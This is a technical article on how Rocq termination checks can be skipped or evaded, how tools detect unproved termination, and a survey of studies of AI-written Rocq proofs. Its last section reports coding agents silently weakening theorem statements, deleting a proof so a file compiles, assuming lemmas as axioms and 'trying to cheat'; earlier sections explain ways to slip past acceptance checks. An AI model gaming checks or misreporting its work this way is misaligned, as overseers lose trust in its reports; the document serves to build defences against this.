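Rocq also lets the user turn off the termination check, either for all following definitions with `Unset Guard Checking` or for a single one with the attribute `#[bypass_check(guard)]`. With either, Rocq accepts `steps` as a plain `Fixpoint` with no obligations, and `Compute (steps 3)` returns 7. The decreasing argument still determines when Rocq unfolds a call. Rocq also accepts the function with `f n = S (f n)`, whose unfolding equation can be used to prove `False` without any declared axiom.

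### Extraction

Whichever of these methods the user chose, extraction gives essentially the same program. With ordinary OCaml integers in place of `nat` and without the wrappers that some tools add, it is:

```
let rec steps n =
  if n <= 1 then 0
  else if n mod 2 = 0 then 1 + steps (n / 2)
  else 1 + steps (3 * n + 1)
```

It returns 7 for the input 3. The axioms disappear along with the proofs that use them, so the program doesn't depend on the counter in `build` or on a constructor that an axiom fails to provide. The same is true for the contradictory measure and the vacuous `R'`.

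Erasure also removes the protection that a premise gives inside Rocq, where nobody can call `steps_rec` on a number without proving that its sequence ends. The OCaml function takes only the number. If the conjecture is false, some input makes the OCaml program run forever (or until the integers overflow), and the function's type doesn't show this. The definition f n = S (f n) always extracts to an OCaml function that calls itself on the same number without end, whether the user admits n < n or takes an unsatisfiable accessibility proof as an argument.

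The Rocq Prover manual's chapter on extraction calls an axiom logical if it is a proposition, as `steps_obligation_2` and `collatz` are. Logical axioms do not appear in the extracted code, but if extraction encounters one, it issues a warning as a reminder that inconsistent axioms may lead to incorrect or non-terminating programs. Rocq cannot tell whether an axiom is consistent, so functional extensionality can trigger the warning just as 3n + 1 < n can. The absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a program does not depend on such an axiom. Erasure removes references to an axiom that occurs only inside proofs, so extracting `steps` alone may never reach it.

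An informative axiom provides data. The user creates one by ending the definition of a function of type `nat -> nat` with `Admitted`, or by admitting a hole that stands for a number. Extraction has no code for such an axiom. The manual first states that extraction fails in this case, but its detailed description is that Rocq issues a warning and inserts an exception labelled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED", which the user must replace with real code. Admitting data is easier to notice than admitting termination because the program fails as soon as it needs the missing value.

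Users can supply the missing OCaml code for an axiom with `Extract Constant`. Rocq copies this code into the output without checking it, so the code for an admitted `steps` could count steps correctly, loop or always return 0, regardless of what the user had assumed about `steps` in Rocq.

Turning off the flag `Extraction AccessOpaque`, which is on by default, makes extraction treat proofs that end with `Qed` as axioms. For a `Function` definition closed with `Qed`, these include `steps_terminate`, so extraction would misleadingly report an informative axiom even if the user had proved every obligation.

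## Which checks reveal unproved termination

A reader can check in several ways whether the functions in a Rocq file have complete termination proofs. Every check misses some cases, and evaluation also raises false alarms. In the table, "nothing" means the check finds no fault.

| Case | Compilation | `Compute` | Tests on extracted code | Search for `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` | `rocqchk -o` | Reading the statement |
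|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation left open | error | error | error | nothing | error | no file to check | no theorem to read |
| Admitted decrease | nothing | nothing, or stuck | at most a loop | depends on the command | axiom | axiom | nothing |
| Admitted well-foundedness | nothing | stuck | at most a loop | depends on the command | axiom | axiom | nothing |
| Guard checking disabled | nothing | at most a loop | at most a loop | nothing | unchecked function | unchecked function | nothing |
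| Undischarged premise | nothing | needs a proof | at most a loop | nothing | nothing | nothing | premise |
| Opaque but complete proof | nothing | may get stuck | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

### Compilation

Compilation catches unproved termination only when an obligation is still open. Using the unfinished function later in the file causes an error. Even if nothing uses it, compilation should fail at the end of the file, because a compiled file is a module and Rocq does not close a module with open obligations. In an interactive session, the user may never reach the end of the file.

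With guard checking disabled, Rocq's messages can even mislead. The Rocq Prover manual shows a session that begins with `Unset Guard Checking` and continues with this definition:

```
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
```

Rocq accepts the definition of `f` and reports that `f` is "recursively defined (guarded on 1st argument)". The message only indicates which argument is supposed to decrease. Rocq has not checked that it does, and `f 0` is a proof of `False`.

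The command `rocq c -vos` skips all opaque proofs and produces an interface file with the statements. A decrease lemma whose script fails can therefore go undetected if the script ends with `Qed`. According to the Rocq Prover manual, this mode is only for development, and users should produce standard `.vo` files at the end, which requires Rocq to check every proof.

### Running the function

`Compute` is a poor test of termination proofs. `steps 5` and `steps 10` evaluate to the correct numbers even with the false measure from the Collatz example. But gcd with the proof `lt_wf_q` gets stuck immediately because that proof is opaque, even though it is complete.

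A stuck result shows which constant to check next. The long output for gcd ends in `lt_wf_q 18`, so the user can run `Print Assumptions lt_wf_q`. If Rocq prints "Closed under the global context", the proof uses no axioms and the stuck result was a false alarm. The constant `collatz` blocks the other version of `steps`, and `Print Assumptions collatz` lists `collatz` itself as an axiom.

If guard checking was off, evaluation may run forever. Writing `Timeout 10` before a command interrupts it after ten seconds, but this doesn't distinguish an endless computation from a slow one, and slow computations are common on `nat`.

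Extraction erases proofs and logical axioms, so tests on extracted code run the recursion with no proofs to block it. They can find an input on which the program loops, but they can't detect a missing termination proof. Nobody knows of an input that makes the extracted `steps` loop.

### Searching the text

A search for forbidden words is fast, gives line numbers and covers functions that no theorem mentions. But a search for `Admitted` misses `Admit Obligations`, which also skips the false obligation of `steps`. A case-insensitive search for `admit` finds both, though it misses axioms declared without that word. The Coq manual's source file *assumptions.rst* describes assumptions as axioms, parameters, hypotheses or variables, so the line `Parameter collatz : well_founded R` has the same effect as admitting the lemma.

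Both the `Guard Checking` flag and the attribute `#[bypass_check(guard)]` can disable guard checking. A search for `Unset Guard Checking` can miss uses of the flag, because Rocq treats comments and line breaks as blanks and therefore also accepts `Unset Guard (* note *) Checking`. The Rocq Prover manual recommends the command-line arguments `-set` and `-unset` for project-wide settings, so a build file should be able to disable guard checking for a source file that mentions neither the flag nor the attribute. `Print Typing Flags` shows whether guard checking is on at a given point.

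A search also produces false matches. Coq's *bug_14317.v*, a regression test, contains the line `Fail Unset Guard Checking` inside a section. Rocq rejects the flag change there, and the test passes because `Fail` succeeds only if the command after it fails.

Better search patterns can still miss cases, because notations and plugins can extend Rocq's syntax while it runs. The manual warns that it would be extremely difficult to write an external program that parses Rocq files properly, and advises tool authors to leave the parsing to Rocq. The axiom can also be in an imported library, as with the version of `admit` that uses a hidden proof of `False`. A text search gives quick feedback before the slower checks, but a search that finds nothing does not justify accepting a file.

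### Print Assumptions

Coq's *Vernacular commands* defines `Print Assumptions` as a command that displays the axioms, parameters and variables on which a theorem or definition depends. It works on the finished terms, so the command that created an axiom makes no difference. For the measure version of `steps`, the output should look like this, with the statement simplified:

```
Print Assumptions steps.

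Axioms:
steps_obligation_2
  : forall n : nat, (forall m : nat, m < n -> nat) ->
    1 < n -> Nat.even n = false -> 3 * n + 1 < n
```

The output includes the axiom's statement, so a reader can try it on n = 3 and see that it is false. The command lists the same axiom for any theorem that mentions `steps`, because it also searches the bodies of definitions.

The manual's sample for disabled guard checking is a version of Ackermann's function that is not structural in its first argument:

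```
Print Assumptions ackermann.

Axioms:
ackermann is assumed to be guarded.
```

This function does terminate. The output would have the same form for a function that calls itself on the same argument forever, so the user still has to find out whether a given function terminates.

An entry in the output of `Print Assumptions` may be unrelated to termination. Functional extensionality, for example, usually appears because the lemmas that Equations generates depend on it. The command is therefore most useful when the user compares its output with a list of axioms they accept.

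`Print Assumptions` covers only the names it is given and their dependencies. Suppose a file defines a merge sort with guard checking off, extracts it to OCaml, and proves a theorem about a separate insertion sort. The theorem can be free of axioms even though the extracted merge sort has no termination proof. The user should therefore run the command on both the theorem and the function that will be used. According to the Rocq Prover changelog, the command has accepted several names at once since version 9.2 (March 2026). It now also follows the statements of axioms, so checking an admitted lemma about `steps` also reports the axiom inside `steps`, which earlier versions could omit.

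The command can fail to report disabled checks. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' list of serious errors, has two open entries for this failure in its version 8.20 edition. Both involve functors, which are modules that take other modules as parameters. In both cases the separate checker rejects the compiled file, and the developers rate the risk as moderate without that checker and as none with it.

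### rocqchk

The checker `rocqchk`, formerly `coqchk`, reads compiled `.vo` files and type-checks their contents again, along with all the libraries they depend on. It runs as a separate program, so a plugin that corrupted the original Rocq session cannot affect it. It also has no virtual machine, so it avoids one source of errors in the main system.

A normal exit code does not mean that the file is free of axioms, because an axiom is not a type error. Disabled guard checking doesn't cause a failure either. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019) introduced the flag that disables guard checking. A reviewer of that change noted that Coq's test suite failed because the checker ignored the flags stored with each definition. After the fix, the checker followed those flags, so it skips the guard condition wherever the original session did.

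The option `-o` makes the omissions visible by printing a summary at the end. The source of this summary in OCaml's package of Rocq 9.0 gives the exact headings. If `steps` is in a file `Solution.v` and no loaded library declares axioms, the summary should be, in essence:

```
CONTEXT SUMMARY
===============

* Theory: Set is predicative
* Theory: Rewrite rules are not allowed
* Axioms:
    Solution.steps_obligation_2
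* Constants/Inductives relying on type-in-type: <none>
* Constants/Inductives relying on unsafe (co)fixpoints: <none>
* Inductives whose positivity is assumed: <none>
```

For the manual's Ackermann function, the list of axioms would be empty, and `Solution.ackermann` would appear under the unsafe (co)fixpoints. The last line, which lists types whose positivity is assumed, also matters for termination. The looping function on the type `Lam` satisfies the guard condition, so only the entry for `Lam` would show that Rocq had skipped the positivity check.

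`rocqchk` lists the axioms in the whole environment, whereas `Print Assumptions` lists only those that a given name depends on. `rocqchk` therefore finds the unproved merge sort next to the verified insertion sort, but it also lists unused axioms from loaded libraries. It prints axiom names without their statements, so a reader can't tell from `steps_obligation_2` alone whether the axiom is false.

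Two further options reduce what the tool checks. `-norec` skips a module's dependencies, and `-admit` accepts a module on the assumption that it was checked before. According to the manual, `-admit` is less secure because someone could replace the compiled file between the two runs.

### Reading the statement

An undischarged premise passes all the axiom checks. The theorem about the unsatisfiable relation R' shows why:

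```
forall (n : nat) (ACC : Acc R' n), steps_rec' n ACC = 7
```

Here `steps_rec'` is the version of `steps_rec` that takes `Acc R' n`. The theorem's proof is complete and uses no axioms, so `Print Assumptions` prints "Closed under the global context" and `rocqchk` has no axioms to list. The assumption `Acc R' n` is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement, so a reader has to notice it there and check whether it ever holds.

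If the premise is a section hypothesis, `Print Assumptions` lists it as a variable while the section is open. After the section closes, it appears only in the theorem's type. The safe order is to close all sections and then read the type that Rocq prints.

The names in a statement can also mislead. If a file defined `is_gcd a b x` as `True`, then `forall a b, is_gcd a b (gcd a b)` would look right but be trivially true. Notations can hide what a symbol stands for, and `Set Printing All` displays terms without them. According to the manual's chapter on `rocqchk`, the tool does not check the naming information in compiled files, so a faulty file could make the short name `False` refer to `True`.

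### An acceptance procedure

The user can avoid most of this reading by writing the statement before seeing the solution. For gcd, a file `Spec.v` contains the user's own definition of `is_gcd`. The solution has to supply a function `gcd` and a theorem `gcd_correct`. A second file by the user, `Accept.v`, connects them:

```
Require Spec.
Require Solution.

Definition gcd : nat -> nat -> nat := Solution.gcd.

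Theorem accepted : forall a b : nat, Spec.is_gcd a b (gcd a b).
Proof. exact Solution.gcd_correct. Qed.

Print Assumptions gcd.
Print Assumptions accepted.
```

The definition in the middle compiles only if the function can be called without termination arguments. If `Solution.gcd` still takes an accessibility proof or a premise such as `well_founded R`, its type doesn't match and compilation fails. The theorem fails in the same way if `gcd_correct` has an extra premise. Because the file uses `Require` without `Import`, the solution's short names cannot replace the user's.

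The whole procedure is then as follows.

1. Compile `Spec.v` from the user's own copy and `Solution.v` with the user's own build settings, producing full `.vo` files.
2. Compile `Accept.v`. An error means rejection.
3. Compare both lists from `Print Assumptions` with the allowlist, which is the set of axioms that the user accepts. Reject the solution if either list contains anything else.
4. Run `rocqchk -o` on the compiled `Accept.v`, without `-admit` or `-norec`. Require a normal exit code, no rewrite rules, `<none>` on the last three lines and no axiom whose name begins with `Solution`.

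The allowlist of axioms can be empty if the solution uses `Function` or an explicit accessibility proof. If it uses Equations, the allowlist will usually have to include functional extensionality. The check should compare full names, because a solution can declare its own false axiom and call it `functional_extensionality`. Rocq 9.2 has a flag for printing full names, `Printing Fully Qualified`.

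A check needs to require the theorem as well as a callable function. A common way around the guard condition is to add a counter, called fuel, that falls by one at each call, and to return a default value when it reaches zero. The resulting function is structurally recursive, and a wrapper can supply a fixed amount of fuel, say 1000. The function terminates, so no termination check should reject it, but it returns wrong answers on inputs that need more calls. For gcd, the theorem about all a and b rules out such a function.

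For `steps`, the user could demand the recursive equation:

```
forall n : nat, 1 < n -> steps n = S (steps (next n))
```

A version limited to 1000 steps fails this demand at 2^1001, whose sequence takes 1001 steps. Nobody can currently satisfy the demand with an empty allowlist, because the theorem would prove the Collatz conjecture. If the equation holds, the value of `steps` decreases by one at each term of the sequence above 1. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so every sequence must reach 1.

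### What the procedure still trusts

The procedure relies on the user's statement and the machine that runs the tools. A Rocq file can load OCaml plugins, which could alter the session in which `Accept.v` compiles. If a solution comes from an untrusted source, the user should allow only known plugins and run `rocqchk` in a separate environment.

It also relies on the guard condition being correct, which it was not until recently. Rocq Prover (2025) lists "Fixed incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies" as the first highlight of version 9.1, released on September 15, 2025. The changelog describes three such errors, one of which was that the check missed unguarded uses of a recursive function in arguments other than the decreasing one. The other two arose with nested `match` expressions and from an incorrect evaluation step during the check.

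A proof of `False` built on one of these errors would have defeated the whole procedure. Such a proof needs no axiom and no disabled check, so `Print Assumptions` would have reported no assumptions. `rocqchk` would very probably have accepted the proof, because its source uses the kernel's own modules and the guard condition is part of the kernel. From `False`, a solution can prove any statement the user has fixed in advance, including `accepted`.

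Version 9.1 also fixed an error that made the guard condition inconsistent with propositional extensionality, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. The conflict found in 2013 was of the same kind. The axiom is harmless in itself, but users of an earlier version who had it on their allowlist were exposed to another contradiction.

Errors of this sort are hard to rule out because there is no exact description of what the guard condition should accept. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, trace the checker to a 1994 implementation that several contributors have since extended, restricted and repaired. The checker is now about 1,000 lines of OCaml. They have rewritten it in Rocq as a first step towards a specification, but leave the proof that it guarantees termination to future work.

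How much this matters depends on where the file comes from. In their list, the developers rate a guard error they fixed in 2008 as unlikely to be hit by chance. That is reassuring for code a person writes in good faith, but less so for code from a program that generates thousands of definitions and keeps whichever one Rocq accepts. The practical precaution is to keep the source files and repeat the procedure with each new version of Rocq, because a definition that relied on a now-fixed error should no longer compile.

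## What studies of model-written Rocq have checked

Large language models can now write thousands of lines of Rocq. In some published tests, a person has already defined the functions and stated the theorem, and the model writes only the proof. Rocq has already accepted those functions, so the model doesn't have to show that they terminate. In other tests the model also writes the functions and chooses how to handle termination, whether by using structural recursion, proving the obligations, adding fuel or admitting the claim without proof. Unproved termination is mainly a risk when the model writes the functions, but the most thorough published check was of a test in which it wrote only proofs.

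### Proofs of fixed theorems

*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 100 theorems from 12 Coq projects. Each model had one attempt per theorem and no feedback from Coq. Gemma 4 proved 12 theorems, Llama 3.3 proved 8 and DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1, while Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-OSS proved none. The 21 successes in 600 attempts cover 15 different theorems. A script of three standard automatic tactics also proved 4 of those 15.

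The models wrote only the body of each proof, which the test program placed between a fixed `Proof.` and `Qed.` in a copy of the original file. It then applied four checks:

1. a scan for `Admitted`, `admit`, `Axiom`, `Conjecture`, `Parameter`, `Abort` and `Declare ML Module`, the command that loads an OCaml plugin;
2. compilation with Coq 8.18 in the theorem's own project, with no open obligations;
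3. `Print Assumptions`, with a list of permitted assumptions;
4. `coqchk`, the older name of `rocqchk`.

The scan's list omits `Admit Obligations`, `Hypothesis` and the commands that disable guard checking, but this matters little because `Print Assumptions` catches what they let through. The model cannot add a premise, since the statement is fixed. A proof that exploits an error in the guard condition itself could still pass, and Coq 8.18 predates the fixes in Rocq 9.1. But Llama's responses averaged only 59 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for such a proof.

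Ryan and colleagues have a failure category for unauthorized assumptions but do not publish its count. Their other figures give an upper bound for four of the models. All 100 of GPT-OSS's failures were truncated responses or syntax errors. Truncated, malformed or empty responses account for 98 of Qwen's failures, 97 of Mistral's and 93 of DeepSeek's. At most 11 of these 400 attempts therefore failed for any other reason. The models may have tried to use `admit` more often than this, because truncated responses may also contain it.

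The test fixed the closing command as `Qed`, so the models never had to choose between `Qed` and `Defined`, and the test could not include transparent termination proofs such as Leroy's `iterate_acc`.

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, used a simpler rule. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on two older projects: hs-to-coq, which translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems. With the preceding file and the relevant definitions in the prompt, the best results were:

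| Project | Best model | Theorems proved | Same model without this context |
|---|---|---|---|
| hs-to-coq | o4-mini | 97 of 187 (52%) | 52 (28%) |
| Verdi | GPT-4o | 177 of 579 (31%) | 38 (7%) |

Some of the longer Verdi proofs were identical to the originals, so the models may have memorised them.

Termination doesn't arise in this task, as the functions in hs-to-coq show. For example, the Haskell function `take` returns the first n elements of a list and calls itself on the tail, so its translation is an ordinary structural `Fixpoint`, which Rocq had accepted years before a model tried to prove properties of it.

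Bayazıt and colleagues count a proof as successful if and only if `sertop`, a program that passes commands to Rocq, accepts the preceding file, the theorem and the generated proof. In their printed examples, the generated proof includes the closing `Qed`. Rocq would also accept `Admitted` in its place, so the rule as stated does not exclude an admitted theorem. The study's scripts may exclude one, and the successful proofs printed in the paper are complete.

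In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also work with given lemmas. Their agent, a model that calls tools and reacts to the results, proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas and 30.9% of a set of lemmas about C programs. The C functions don't have to pass Rocq's guard condition, because another tool turns claims about them into statements for Rocq to prove.

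*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) describes an interface that gives agents live access to Rocq's proof state. On 244 competition problems, success rates with this interface ranged from 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The gap between these results and the 3.5% in the open-weight test is weak evidence about the models alone, because the agents could also retry and the theorems were different.

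Their acceptance rule resembles the one for the open-weight models. The file up to the proof must stay unchanged, and the agent may not use forbidden commands or new imports. A separate program recompiles the file in a clean directory and compares the output of `Print Assumptions` with a list of standard axioms. The ban on imports prevents a library from introducing a redefinition, but it can also reject valid proofs. Tactics such as `lia` need an import, so the interface now loads them in advance. If a task required new functions, the ban would rule out `Function` and Equations unless the original file already loaded them.

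### Existing programs with new statements

Two projects fall between the tasks. People had already written the programs, but the model helped to write the statements about them.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to verify part of CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq programs. This part names every intermediate result of a program. The model used as its template an existing proof for a related transformation, which had taken human experts several months. Paraskevopoulou reports about 6,000 lines of new proof in 94.5 hours in the published version, but 7,800 lines and 96 hours in the preprint's abstract. She guided the work with 114 prompts and wrote no proofs herself, apart from correcting two tactic calls.

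Claude Code routinely used admits as placeholders. It sketched the thirteen cases of the main theorem, admitted the difficult parts and filled them in later. The last two admits in the main proof relied on the false assumption that certain variables could never have the same name. Claude Code repaired the proof once the problem was clear. This is the nearest published parallel to a false decrease obligation, because Rocq accepted the surrounding proof while the false claim was admitted.

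A different change was harder to notice. The project tried to prove that if a source program runs forever, so does its compiled version. The theorem statement measured running time with fuel and required the compiled program to use at least as much as the source. That statement was false because a simple function call takes three steps in the source and two after compilation. Claude Code removed the bound and filled in zero for the fuel without reporting the problem. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only while proving the top-level theorem.

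The fuel here is part of the semantics of the compiled language, where evaluation is a relation that Rocq does not have to run, so it is not a way around the guard condition. But a proof about termination can become easy because its statement has changed, as it did here, and checking for axioms would not detect that. In another case, a file compiled because Claude Code had deleted the proof it was supposed to fix.

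Paraskevopoulou reviewed statements and proofs, and had the model remove the admits. She leaves the result about nonterminating programs to future work. She does not report a final run of `Print Assumptions`, but the proof and its history are public, so others can run the command.

Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes an outdated premise that remained in the proof of CertiGC, a verified garbage collector written in C that sorts objects by age. The original proof assumed that no older object points to a younger one. A new version of the collector lets programs update old objects, which makes this assumption false. Codex proposed a weaker condition, that the collector has a record of every pointer from an older object to a younger one, and Wang accepted it after review.

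After Rocq had accepted the main theorem, an audit found the old assumption still in the specification of the C code. With that assumption, the theorem would not have covered the programs that the new version was meant to support. Reading the path from the program's specification to the theorem revealed the assumption, but an axiom check would have missed it.

### Functions and proofs written by the model

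Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had Claude Opus 4.7 build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. The model received the requirements in English and wrote the functions, their specifications and the proofs in Rocq 9.0.1. It finished within 30 minutes, and nobody read or edited its work during the run. The Rocq code has 1,859 lines:

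| Content | Lines |
|---|---|
| Function definitions | 821 |
| Types | 116 |
| Specifications and proofs | 922 |

Extraction produced 2,848 lines of C++, to which the model added 88 lines for input, output and other connections to the machine. The program passed all 265 tests the model had written. It also ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without a crash or a hang. In a parallel run with Dafny, a language whose verifier searches for proofs automatically, the model did not finish the verification in 30 minutes.

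The paper says the model defines functions with `Definition` or `Fixpoint` and does not mention Program, `Function` or Equations. The interpreter may not need well-founded recursion. The printed function for a jump instruction is a short calculation without recursion, and searching a list of registers or memory cells uses structural recursion.

The difficult recursion is in the loop around these functions. The verified function `step` executes a single instruction, but a program on the interpreter may run forever, so a Rocq function that repeated `step` until the program halted would need fuel or a termination premise. The paper does not specify where the loop is, though the 88 lines of C++ are a natural place for it. Machine code can easily contain an instruction that jumps to itself, so the absence of hangs suggests that something limits the number of steps or that each input ran only a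 few instructions, not that an unbounded loop terminates.

Fang and Xiong describe accepting code if it compiles and then passes tests. This rule does not support their claim that a model cannot get a false proof past the compiler, because Rocq also compiles files with admitted lemmas, and the paper describes neither a scan for them nor an axiom check. The tests provide some protection against admitted functions, since a missing function body would probably cause a failure when an instruction needed it, but they cannot detect admitted proofs, which extraction erases.

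The model also wrote the specifications, so a weak statement could pass unnoticed. One of the printed theorems is that if the machine has 32 registers before a step, it has 32 afterwards. Its premise is harmless because it holds for any ordinary starting state. But nobody read the theorems during the run, and someone has to read each one to check that its premises are harmless.

Spiwack's (2026) blog post for the software company Tweag, *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes a smaller project in which he worked with a coding agent. He wrote the specifications for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and the agent wrote nearly all the code and the proofs. The result includes a proof file of more than 7,000 lines and runs as OCaml after extraction. Spiwack does not name the model. He found the work much faster than writing a program and its proof by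 hand, but not faster than writing only the program.

The agent altered Spiwack's specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. It once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Spiwack gives no counts and does not say whether any of the assumed lemmas concerned termination. A SAT solver would have been a useful case for studying termination, because the usual algorithm chooses a value for a variable and calls itself on the simplified formula, which is not a syntactic part of the original. The agent probably needed a measure, fuel or some other termination argument, but Spiwack does not mention one.

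Spiwack relied on careful reading and found it difficult, because important statements are easy to miss among thousands of lines of changed proof. He recommends keeping these statements apart from the rest, with at most trivial proofs, so that any change is visible. A separate `Spec.v`, as in the acceptance procedure for gcd, does this.

Admitted claims are part of the method that Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, developed for distributed databases. Their agents write the program and its proof together, in small steps, and use `Admitted` for whatever is missing. This can be a lemma or the body of a function, as in their example of a counter:

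```
Definition inc (s : t) : t.
Admitted.
```

Rocq checks the unfinished file after each step. A false decrease obligation would pass this check and be discovered only when the agents tried to prove it.

The system succeeded on all seven of its specifications, which took an average of 6.8 hours and cost an average of $106 each. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each succeeded on two. The system measures a program's speed as soon as its code is complete, even if the proof is not. Before accepting a result, it requires that no `Admitted` remain and runs an audit to confirm that the proof is complete, the result is not trivial and the program has the expected interface. Agarwal and colleagues list the audit among the design choices that affected their results, which suggests that it rejected some finished proofs.

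Viennot and colleagues also set five larger tasks in which agents write definitions, functions and lemmas, including one on finite automata and one on a ledger. For these tasks, the test program rebuilds the project in a separate directory, compiles prepared tests against it and checks the assumptions each test depends on. A function that no test uses could go unchecked, and one with too little fuel could pass if the tests only compare sample values.

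### How the acceptance rules compare

The last column lists what could pass under each rule as published. It does not imply that anything did.

| Work | Written by the model | Rule for success | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | proof | scan, compilation, `Print Assumptions`, `coqchk` | errors in Coq itself |
| Bayazıt and colleagues | proof | Rocq accepts the commands | admitted theorems and other axioms |
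| Viennot and colleagues, exercises | proof | unchanged file, scan, compilation, `Print Assumptions` | errors in Rocq itself |
| Viennot and colleagues, projects | functions and proofs | tests compile, with an axiom check for each | functions that no test uses, and wrong results outside the tests |
| Paraskevopoulou | statements and proofs | compilation, removal of admits, human review | weakened statements or axioms that the reviewer overlooks |
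| Wang | some definitions, lemmas and proofs | compilation, review of statements and premises | premises that the reviewer overlooks |
| Fang and Xiong | functions, specifications and proofs | compilation, then tests of the extracted program | admitted proofs, disabled guard checks, premises and weak specifications |
| Spiwack | functions and proofs | compilation and human reading | anything the reader overlooks |
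| Agarwal and colleagues | functions and proofs | no `Admitted`, then an audit | axioms under other names, if the audit does not look for them |

In the RISC-V project, running `Print Assumptions` on the theorems and on every extracted function would have revealed any admitted proofs and disabled guard checks. A person would still have had to read the premises and work out what the specifications mean.

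### No measured rate for termination obligations

None of these works appears to report how often a model admits or evades a termination obligation, and no other arXiv paper seems to measure it. Viennot and colleagues come closest with a general statement that agents "sometimes try to cheat" to report success on unfinished tasks, but they do not say how often.

Indirect evidence shows that coding agents leave claims unproved and sometimes change a statement or assume a lemma without being asked. This is enough reason to check termination in generated code, but it does not show how often termination proofs have these problems. A rate for lemmas in general would not show this either, because many decrease obligations need only one call to `lia`, and a model is probably less likely to skip those than a long proof about a compiler. Skipping may be more likely when the right measure is hard to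 find, as in `tree_to_vine`.

A direct measurement would need tasks where the natural function is not structurally recursive, such as gcd, quicksort and a SAT solver, with specifications that the model cannot edit. The experimenters would have to keep both rejected and accepted attempts, and record for each whether the model proved the obligations, used fuel, added a premise, declared an axiom or disabled the guard check. They could also include the recursive equation for the Collatz function `steps`, which nobody can currently prove without axioms, so a quick success would almost certainly mean that the acceptance rule has a gap.
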